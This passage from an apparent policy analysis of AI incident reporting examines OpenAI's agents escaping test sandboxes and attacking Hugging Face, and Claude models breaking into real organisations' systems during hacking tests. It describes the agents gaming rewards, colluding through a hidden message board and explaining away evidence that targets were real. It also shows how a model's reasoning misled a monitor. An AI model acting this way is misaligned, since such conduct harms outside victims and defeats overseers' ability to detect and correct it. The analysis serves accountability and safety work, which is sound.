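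The Commission has not accepted that conclusion. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. MLex notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, though it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that case-by-case assessment provides too little legal certainty. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

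GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is one way to support Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion that the incident was reportable. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in July, one of OpenAI's released models took part in the intrusion, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards. An attack by the prototype alone would not involve a released model, which is consistent with Bastians and Herbosch's warning that future incidents may not be reportable.

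On this route, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail a strict "but for" test. Agents running on the prototype did most of the damage, so the intrusion would probably have happened without GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's idea that internal use can count as placing a model on the market would avoid this problem, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market".

If a Signatory did have to report because of GPT-5.6 Sol, the report should include the prototype in the chain of events and among the factors that contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs, even if the Act does not regulate the prototype directly. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced an attack that prototype agents had developed, and used a credential from the shared message board.

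### Failed safeguards and missed signals

According to OpenAI, sandboxes that it meant to keep separate all used one package service, and many used the same credentials. This let agents communicate with each other and, once they found flaws in the service, escape the sandboxes. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. It had focused this monitoring on internal coding work rather than research. Item 8 covers the sandbox separation as a failed mitigation and the monitoring as a missing one.

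The early July repair shows why the diagnosis mattered. After the crash, security staff blocked the known route to administrator access, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July. The repair addressed a software flaw, but the agents were still looking for ways out and found others. AECL's switch repair on the Therac-25 had a similar weakness.

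OpenAI explains much less about why its staff did not act sooner. An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert also found the message board. Yet OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July and decided whether testing could resume.

OpenAI does not say whom the team told in May, what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, or whether they had the authority to stop a run. The decision may have looked reasonable at the time, since probing a network could easily seem like part of an agent's task in a hacking test. An investigator using CAST would have asked about this.

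Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from new runs that started on or after 7 July. It would have helped only if it had also led someone to investigate the behaviour. Restarting the tests without understanding the message board is more directly linked to the harm. OpenAI describes the repairs but does not otherwise explain how it decided to restart.

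These omissions matter little on the narrow reading of item 8, which covers only the model's behaviour. On the broad reading, they are the main gap in the analysis, because the agents ran all their commands at Hugging Face after the restart.

The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August also differ in tone. In the technical report, OpenAI says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead, and in it OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in its response and escalation contributed to the incident. OpenAI says in both that it is still reviewing its processes. In a real filing, it would have to provide this part of the root cause analysis in a later report.

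### What training rewarded

The most important finding under item 8 is that agents sometimes earned rewards during reinforcement learning by exploiting their environment. OpenAI found this by searching its training records. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It reached the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the timestamp. The agent changed it by taking control of the machine it was running on. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the prototype.

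OpenAI found a similar trend in communication between agents. Agents with no tool for working together occasionally left notes for one another in shared systems. The overall rate of this behaviour stayed roughly constant during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour carried over from other training tasks, in which it rewarded agents for collaborating through an official tool.

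The finding about rewards goes further than OpenAI's first explanation. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that in July the company said the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to achieve a narrow testing goal. That statement does not explain why the agents were willing to do so. The finding identifies an earlier event that OpenAI controlled and a plausible mechanism connecting it to the behaviour.

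The evidence, which consists of examples and rising trends, still falls short of proof. OpenAI does not say how many rewards went to such behaviour. A model might also find more loopholes as it becomes more capable, even if none had ever earned a reward. In the blog post, OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a stronger test, in which researchers would remove particular training data and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI could try this on a smaller model to limit the cost.

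The training problem is linked to the missed signals because OpenAI trained the prototype while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. If staff had closed both in late May, the prototype would have had fewer chances to learn from them. The commentary in Huxiu goes further and argues that continued training made the problem permanent in the model's weights. OpenAI's evidence does not show that, and later training might weaken the learned behavior.

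OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to appear there than a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A factor of 47 is too large to dismiss, but it does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because agents tended to work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that working longer made an agent more likely to join the message board. To separate the effects of difficulty and time, OpenAI would have to give agents the same amount of time on possible and impossible tasks.

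OpenAI's account comes closest to a controlled experiment in its tests of safeguards. After the incident, its researchers measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of a commercial product in place. The missing protections would then account for at least 99 percent of such attacks, by the formula for the attributable share in the insulin example. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, called the experiments preliminary, and published neither the original rate nor the number of runs.

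It also does not name the model used in this experiment, which was probably not the prototype. Nobody can currently test the prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI stopped all use of it by 25 July, and METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers could not query it. The company locked the weights away instead of deleting them, so investigators could still replay the incident in future.

OpenAI groups the behaviour into four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting other agents' goals. The label "persistence" explains little by itself, because it only restates that the agents did not give up. OpenAI does give a cause, which is that it had trained the prototype to be persistent. It describes the fourth pattern more than it explains it. In its example, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging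 Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline on a shared board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and OpenAI does not explain why they acted differently.

The technical report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. This fits poorly with the report's own findings that agents built a message board in May, used one again in June and set up another in July, and that the underlying habits were growing stronger in training.

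### Three investigators, three views

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with the research organisation Redwood Research each investigated the intrusion with different evidence.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The intrusion | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | Activity on its own systems | Training and test records, security logs | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
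| Explains best | What the attackers reached | How training and weak safeguards contributed | How agents cooperated and why they joined |
| Leaves open | Which model was responsible | Why staff did not act sooner | The role of training, safeguards and staff |

Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, KQED reports. Hugging Face's first disclosure described tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). It also reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials (quoted in IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* suggests that Hugging Face could not identify the attacking model from more than 17,000 logged events. A victim can use its own records to establish the harm and the sequence of events on its servers. Explaining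 why the model behaved as it did requires records that only the provider holds.

METR and Redwood Research had access to some of those records. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read, or had AI systems read, the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had a method for producing the correct answers. The agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted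 the answers and passed.

The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to deter agents that already had them. OpenAI mentions the mistaken assumption in its blog post, but the technical report still describes stealing solutions as the aim.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for METR's outside review. The review officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but METR saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt on 6 July. It could therefore describe the agents' willingness to help one another in July, but could not test one OpenAI researcher's suggestion that training had produced it in May and June. The alert of 27 June fell within the official dates, but none of the seven agreed questions covered how staff had responded to it.

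The end date limited the review too. Agents gained much greater control over OpenAI's systems on 19 July, one day before the company copied the message board for the investigation. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that mattered, but cannot rule it out.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The review is therefore good evidence of how the attack unfolded, but it does not independently support the finding about rewards. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated "key findings", but it does not specify which ones.

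OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost beyond what it notes in the text. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. They also admit that some of their editorial judgements were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

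A reader's comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticises OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wants reviewers to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates US transport accidents. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has asked for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did. These records would let outsiders check a causal account, but unedited logs of a successful attack could also help other attackers.

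*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by another think tank, IAPS, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. If the reports are accurate, the warning belongs in a full root cause analysis, because it would mean the company had foreseen the risk. The technical report does not mention such a warning.

### Matching the remedies to the causes

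OpenAI contained the incident by shutting down ExploitGym, the prototype and models derived from it. It also temporarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest commercial models. Most of OpenAI's longer-term measures correspond to a cause in its own account, although Measure 9.2 does not require this.

| Cause that OpenAI identifies | Corresponding remedy | State on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
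| Sandboxes shared a service with a route to the internet | Removal of the service, stronger isolation and tighter network limits | Partly in place |
| Software that monitors reasoning did not cover these tests | Monitoring of all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required, with some workloads still awaiting upgrades |
| Staff did not escalate early signs | Thresholds for escalation, named teams and clear authority to stop a run | Partly in development |
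| Training rewarded the exploitation of loopholes | Grading of how an agent completes a task, and thresholds for intervening in training | Being expanded |
| Impossible tasks gave agents no safe way to stop | Rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping | Being expanded |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | In development |

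The measures against the training problem are the hardest to judge. OpenAI gives no results showing that the new grading reduces exploitation. Agents in the incident tried to make cheating look legitimate to an automated scorer, so training with a stricter grader might make some models better at hiding their cheating.

OpenAI offers more evidence for monitoring. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test. Küsters, an expert at cep, adds that detecting one known case afterwards is different from raising useful alerts in daily operation, because genuine cases are rare.

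Suppose that 100 out of a million agent runs are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. The AI Office would need OpenAI's false-alarm rate to judge whether staff could keep up with the alerts, but OpenAI has not published it.

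The new rules for staff depend on the same figure. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was correct and the responders knew what had caused it, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as among the most severe. OpenAI was still working out the severity levels when it published the report.

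## Anthropic's account of four intrusions during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

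These incidents are a good test of item 8 because the harm required two conditions. The models could reach people outside the test only because the connection was open, and they would have done little damage if they had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real.

### The four incidents

Each model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a standard hacking test in which the participant breaks into a fictional target to find hidden information. The company Irregular built all four exercises. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, and no prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

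| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then entered another organisation's system and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and copied and changed user data | The company's system stopped responding |
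| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public registry, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test environment shut it down, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic started its review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It could initially reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs but missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

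### A changing diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. A month later, in a post that TechSpot dismissed as "corpo-speak", Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

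On 9 September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which judges the models' behaviour misaligned. It still treats the misconfiguration as the immediate cause but adds the models' conduct as a second. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning", and recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

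noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that this contradicts the July explanation. Anthropic accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It had published the first account a week after starting its review, so a revision was likely.

The new work also undermined a reassuring claim in the July post, that the most recent model had stopped once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Anyone writing an incident report from the original transcript alone would have treated an unlikely outcome as evidence of a reliable safeguard.

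### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, questioned the models partway through the transcripts, examined their internal activity and replayed key moments with altered evidence. It studied three incidents in depth and made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth, from January. The table shows some of the replays.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
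| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | The model said the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but still acted outside the test in about 45 percent |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays |
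| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | It accessed the company's system in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It accessed the system in 23 percent of replays, mostly only to read |
| Research model | Allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

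The first row is the strongest evidence of misalignment. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned whether it had permission.

Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide its actions or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It is less clear whether the models' reasoning was candid. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told its operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Its internal activity also weakly suggested doubts it had not expressed. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

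Misleading reasoning can defeat a monitor even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor came to treat it that way too. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A root cause analysis that reported only "no concealment" would omit this weakness.

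### Three versions of item 8

Anthropic's posts are public explanations, and nothing indicates how it would complete item 8. The entries below are invented but use the facts Anthropic has published.

| Causes named | What the report might say | Corrective measures that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Only the misconfiguration | "We told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with our test partner, it did, and it attacked real systems in the belief that they were part of the exercise." | Isolate test environments, check every connection before a run, state which targets are allowed and set requirements for partners |
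| Only the model's behaviour | "The model explained away evidence that its targets were real and continued attacking them to complete its task." | Change the training, test the model on impossible tasks and restrict its use until the results improve |
| Both | "An open connection let the model reach real systems, and its disregard for evidence that they were real led it to continue attacking them. Removing either condition would probably have prevented most of the harm." | Take both sets of measures, and make monitoring less dependent on the model's own reasoning |

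The first version covers both kinds of factor that item 8 names, since the false statement was an input and the isolation was a failed mitigation. It could therefore look complete without mentioning the model's behaviour, which item 8 covers only because its list of factors is open-ended. The second version is visibly incomplete because it leaves out a failed mitigation. Item 8's wording thus makes the model's behaviour easier to omit than the engineering error, although the behaviour may matter more for systemic risk.

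The third version is the most accurate, and it should not divide the blame into percentages. The rate of such incidents is the probability of an open connection multiplied by the probability that the model attacks a real system through it. If 1 test in 50 has an open connection and the model attacks in 82 percent of those, an attack occurs in about 1.6 percent of tests. Reducing open connections to 1 test in 500 would lower that to 0.16 percent, while leaving them at 1 in 50 but using a model that attacks in 33 percent of those tests would lower it to 0.66 percent.

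On these figures, better isolation is the more effective remedy for tests. But in a product meant to have internet access, the first probability is 1, and better isolation of tests does not help. Only the model's behaviour and the product's safeguards can prevent an attack. Anthropic considers an attack unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry one out, and says that its product filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

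Anthropic's measures address both causes. It has hardened its test environments, set requirements for partners and introduced monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and Anthropic is expanding the training that rewards models for stopping appropriately.

### The decisions behind each cause

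On the broad reading of item 8, the report would also have to explain why each condition existed. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it disclosed a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is legitimately blocked. Anthropic chose the version without these exercises, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable.

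Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with a wider range of such exercises had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Because both came from the same partly trained model, this is better evidence than a comparison between different generations of Claude.

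The account of the misconfiguration is much less detailed. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but does not explain what the two companies had agreed or who was supposed to check the connection. The problem went unnoticed from January to July. In the January incident, a second fault, in Anthropic's own harness, prevented the model from ending the task. The model tried to give up once before the intrusion and seven more times during the run. A full analysis would have to explain why nobody noticed these attempts for seven months.

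### A disposition or a reasonable response?

The argument that the response was reasonable starts with the false instruction. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, and attacking another system was the assigned task. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, sees the same problem in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and describes OpenAI's as more about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, adds that neither company's intrusions would have happened without prompting, and asks in the headline whether the disclosure was marketing. Both commented before the September assessment.

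This argument also weakens one of Anthropic's comparisons. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 percent of the outputs from the incident to be signs of a real system, while the original model clearly did so for only about 1 percent. But the copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. A sensible participant who trusts the organiser would also be slower to conclude that the environment was real.

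However, enough evidence can outweigh trust in the organiser. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the environment is real, and each new sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each independent sign multiplies the odds by four. After five signs, the odds are 1,024 to 999, or about even. After ten, they are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real environment. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 further actions after reaching the internet.

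The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. A perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, so ten signs might be little better evidence than one. The research model concluded that it was in such a replica, and some of its evidence supported that, but it should also have considered how unlikely it was that anyone had built one.

The case for a disposition is strongest for Mythos 5, whose behaviour barely changed when its stated beliefs did. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. Such large differences are hard to attribute to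 the test environment alone.

Anthropic found related behaviour outside hacking. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in about 60 percent of runs. The older Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70 percent, so the tendency is not unique to Mythos 5. These rates are limited as evidence because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the simulated hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

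A cleaner test would run the full exercise twice, changing only whether the prompt is truthful about internet access. If the attacks disappeared with a truthful prompt, the false instruction would be the better explanation. The model's disposition would be the better explanation if the attacks continued despite clear evidence of real victims and no permission to attack them. Giving the same exercise to human experts would show how soon a reasonable participant stops. Anthropic thinks the effort needed to publish the software would probably have alerted a human, but it reports no comparison with human participants.

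An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, comes close to the truthful version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and that the model still took unauthorised actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The misconfiguration therefore cannot explain all of Mythos 5's misconduct.

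XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behave better. Training could have improved the models, or they could be behaving better because they recognize that they are being tested. If they are reacting to the test, a lower rate of misbehavior in tests would be poor evidence that a corrective measure had worked.

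The evidence supports a disposition more clearly in Mythos 5 than in the other models. Opus 4.7 largely stopped when it detected that it lacked permission, and the other two would abandon a broken task. A Signatory reporting all four incidents together should therefore analyze each model separately.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. In October, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

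### Whether Anthropic filed a report

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed a serious incident report about any of the four incidents, though Anthropic may have filed one confidentially. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials on 31 July confirming talks with both companies, but talks are not a formal report. In December, according to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". By contrast, The Next Web names the spokesperson who confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

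If the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applied from 24 July, when Anthropic identified the first three incidents, the initial report was due by 29 July, the day before the public disclosure. If Anthropic filed that day and the incidents remained unresolved, updates were due by 26 August and 23 September. The second update would have had to include the revised diagnosis.

The duty may not have applied, because these were tests of the kind Anthropic runs before releasing a model. In Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), a Commission spokesperson says the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That supports a broad view of the duty to manage risk, but the spokesperson was not discussing incident reports.

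## How the Code's requirements compare with aviation and medical-device reports

The table sets the report that a Signatory owes the AI Office beside the three established European formats.

| | Code of Practice report | Aviation occurrence report | Accident investigation report | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The Signatory | A worker reports, and the employer analyses | An independent state authority | The manufacturer |
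| When a causal finding is due | In the final report, within 60 days of resolution | First results within 30 days and final results in principle within three months, if there is a safety risk | Within 12 months, if possible | In the final report, which has no fixed deadline |
| How events are set out | Free description of the chain of events | Narrative with standard codes | Factual account, separate from the analysis | Description, with codes for the problem and its effects |
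| How causes are expressed | Free-text root cause analysis | No general field, and no set form for the employer's analysis | Findings and a list of causes, contributing factors or both | Description, codes and a statement of whether the root cause is confirmed |
| Protection of evidence | The Signatory keeps documents for at least five years, but need not keep the model | Organisations store the reports in databases | Investigators control the flight recorders, and everyone involved must preserve records | The manufacturer must tell the authority before an investigation alters the device |
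| Counts of similar events | Patterns, with no total to compare them with | None in the report, but authorities can search a shared database | No fixed field | Similar serious incidents and devices on the market |
| Link from cause to remedy | None required | The employer must act on hazards and monitor the results | Recommendations, which recipients must answer within 90 days | Corrective actions with a schedule, and a review of the risk assessment |
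| Outside checking | The AI Office can request information and evaluate the model | The authority monitors the action and can demand more | Other states involved can comment on the report | The authority monitors the investigation and can start its own |
| Publication | Confidential | Confidential, but shared among authorities | Public | Goes to authorities and is not routinely published |
| Rule on blame | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing | No blame, with legal protection for workers | No blame or liability | Submission is not a conclusion that the device failed or caused harm |

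The Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR) for medical devices is the closest match for the Code's report. The MIR includes a field for confirming the root cause and a count of devices on the market, and manufacturers must warn the authority before an investigation alters the device. The Code has no equivalent for any of these.

Aviation offers a better template for reports on unfinished investigations. After 30 days, EASA expects the company responsible for an aircraft's design to report whether it has confirmed the unsafe condition, the cause if known, and any containment measures. The company must also supply a risk assessment showing that the aircraft can keep operating safely until a permanent fix is ready. If the Code required a similar assessment in its four-weekly updates, a Signatory would have to justify keeping a model in service while it still didn't know what went wrong. Companies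 might object to the extra work. According to EU Monitor, many in the aviation industry consider 30 days too short for a preliminary analysis, but there is no evidence that organisations generally miss the deadline.

Like the Code, the EU's aviation accident regulation matches the report to the seriousness of the event, according to Parltrack's summary. Aviation investigators also consider the lessons they expect to learn. If the Code added that criterion, a model's escape from a test environment could warrant a long report even if it caused no harm.

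### The tenfold dose in three formats

The invented case of the tenfold insulin dose shows what each report format would retain. Suppose the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer files an MIR, and that an independent authority also investigates the incident as it would an air accident.

Under item 8, the model's provider might write: "The model misread '4U' as 40 units in 37 of 100 replays. When the document said '4 units' instead, the model made the same error in 4 of 100. Telling the model to check doses against the normal range reduced the errors to 3 in 100. We had not tested the model on abbreviated doses."

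In the Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR), the manufacturer would code the observed problem as a wrong dose and the investigation as B01 (testing of the device). The conclusion might be D01 ("cause traced to device design").

An accident-style report would list contributing factors:

- The hospital's document used an abbreviation that the model could misread.
- The assistant had no instruction to check doses against the normal range.
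- The provider had not tested the model on abbreviated doses.
- Nobody at the hospital questioned the dose before the injection.

| Finding | Prose under item 8 | Codes in the MIR | List of contributing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The abbreviation made the error more likely | Kept, with the error rates | Lost | Kept, with the rates elsewhere in the report |
| An instruction to check doses was missing | Kept | Reduced to "device design" | Kept |
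| Either change would have prevented most errors | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless the analysis explains it |
| The provider had not tested abbreviated doses | Kept on the broad reading of item 8 | Possibly coded as a training or validation problem | Kept |
| Nobody questioned the dose | Outside item 8, because it did not contribute to the output | Lost | Kept |

The MIR's written description can include any detail that the codes leave out, but an analyst who searches only the codes will not find it. Manufacturers might also put the same fault in different categories, with one blaming the assistant's design and another the model's training.

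The MIR handles near misses better. The 26 tenfold errors that pharmacists caught might have led to serious harm, so the manufacturer may have to count them as serious incidents. The manufacturer would also have to give a denominator, although a poor choice could hide the cause. The error rate across all 4,080 dosing conversations was only about 0.8 percent, far lower than in conversations with the abbreviation.

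Of the three, only the list of contributing factors has an obvious place for the hospital's part in the harm. A Signatory could describe the missed check in the chain of events, but it would not have to explain why the check failed.

### Free text or coded causes

Standard cause codes let a regulator find the same cause in reports from different companies. If three providers describe a misread abbreviation as a document error, an input problem and a hallucination, a search for any one of these terms will miss two of the cases. A regulator can also notice more easily that a provider has left out organisational causes if the form has a box for them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) warns that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

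The best argument for free text is that nobody yet knows the right categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that anyone using a list of AI technologies written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now have to file most incidents under "other". In 2026, OpenAI's agents recruited one another through an improvised message board, and few lists of causes written a year earlier would have had a suitable entry for this.

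Even good categories can mislead if people apply them inconsistently. Suppose the AI Office holds 1,000 coded reports, of which 20 share a particular cause. If companies correctly code 16 of those 20 but also wrongly assign the same code to 2 percent of the other 980, it will appear on about 36 reports, fewer than half of which have that cause.

On balance, free text is the better starting point because an analyst can code a written account later, and recode it if the categories change, but cannot reconstruct the account from its codes. The AI Office could assign the codes itself, so that one team applies the same definitions to every Signatory's reports. It could also use language models to help, since researchers have already used them to suggest possible causes from incident reports. A few fixed fields would still be useful for facts that only the Signatory knows, such as whether it has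 confirmed the root cause.

### The provider's own analysis or an independent investigation

A provider can start investigating within hours and already has the weights, the training records and the engineers who built the model. OpenAI found its most important evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion by searching its own training records, which showed rewards for exploiting loopholes. Bringing in outsiders takes time, and each new person with access to the weights is another security risk. Companies can also be frank about their own failures, as Anthropic was when it replaced its first explanation of the 2026 intrusions with a less flattering one.

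The main argument for independent investigators is that they would choose their own questions. OpenAI agreed the questions for METR's outside review, and none covered how its staff had handled the alert in June. A company can answer such questions accurately without disclosing its most important decision. Outsiders may also have no published standard for judging the company's work. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

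The AI Office is not an ideal investigator either. If it has read a provider's Model Report and raised no objection, a thorough investigation might have to criticise the AI Office too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that aviation avoids this problem by separating operators, regulators and investigators. It warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. The paper also cites Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to establish independent investigation authorities for AI.

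Government AI safety institutes are possible candidates for the role of investigator. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a December 2025 expert meeting, describes a structural gap: the institutes have the most technical expertise but no enforcement power. Lacking that power may be an advantage for an investigator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the lack of regulatory authority among the reasons companies cooperate with the NTSB, the US accident investigator. But the institutes depend on voluntary access to models, so they would need a legal right to evidence before they could do the NTSB's job for AI.

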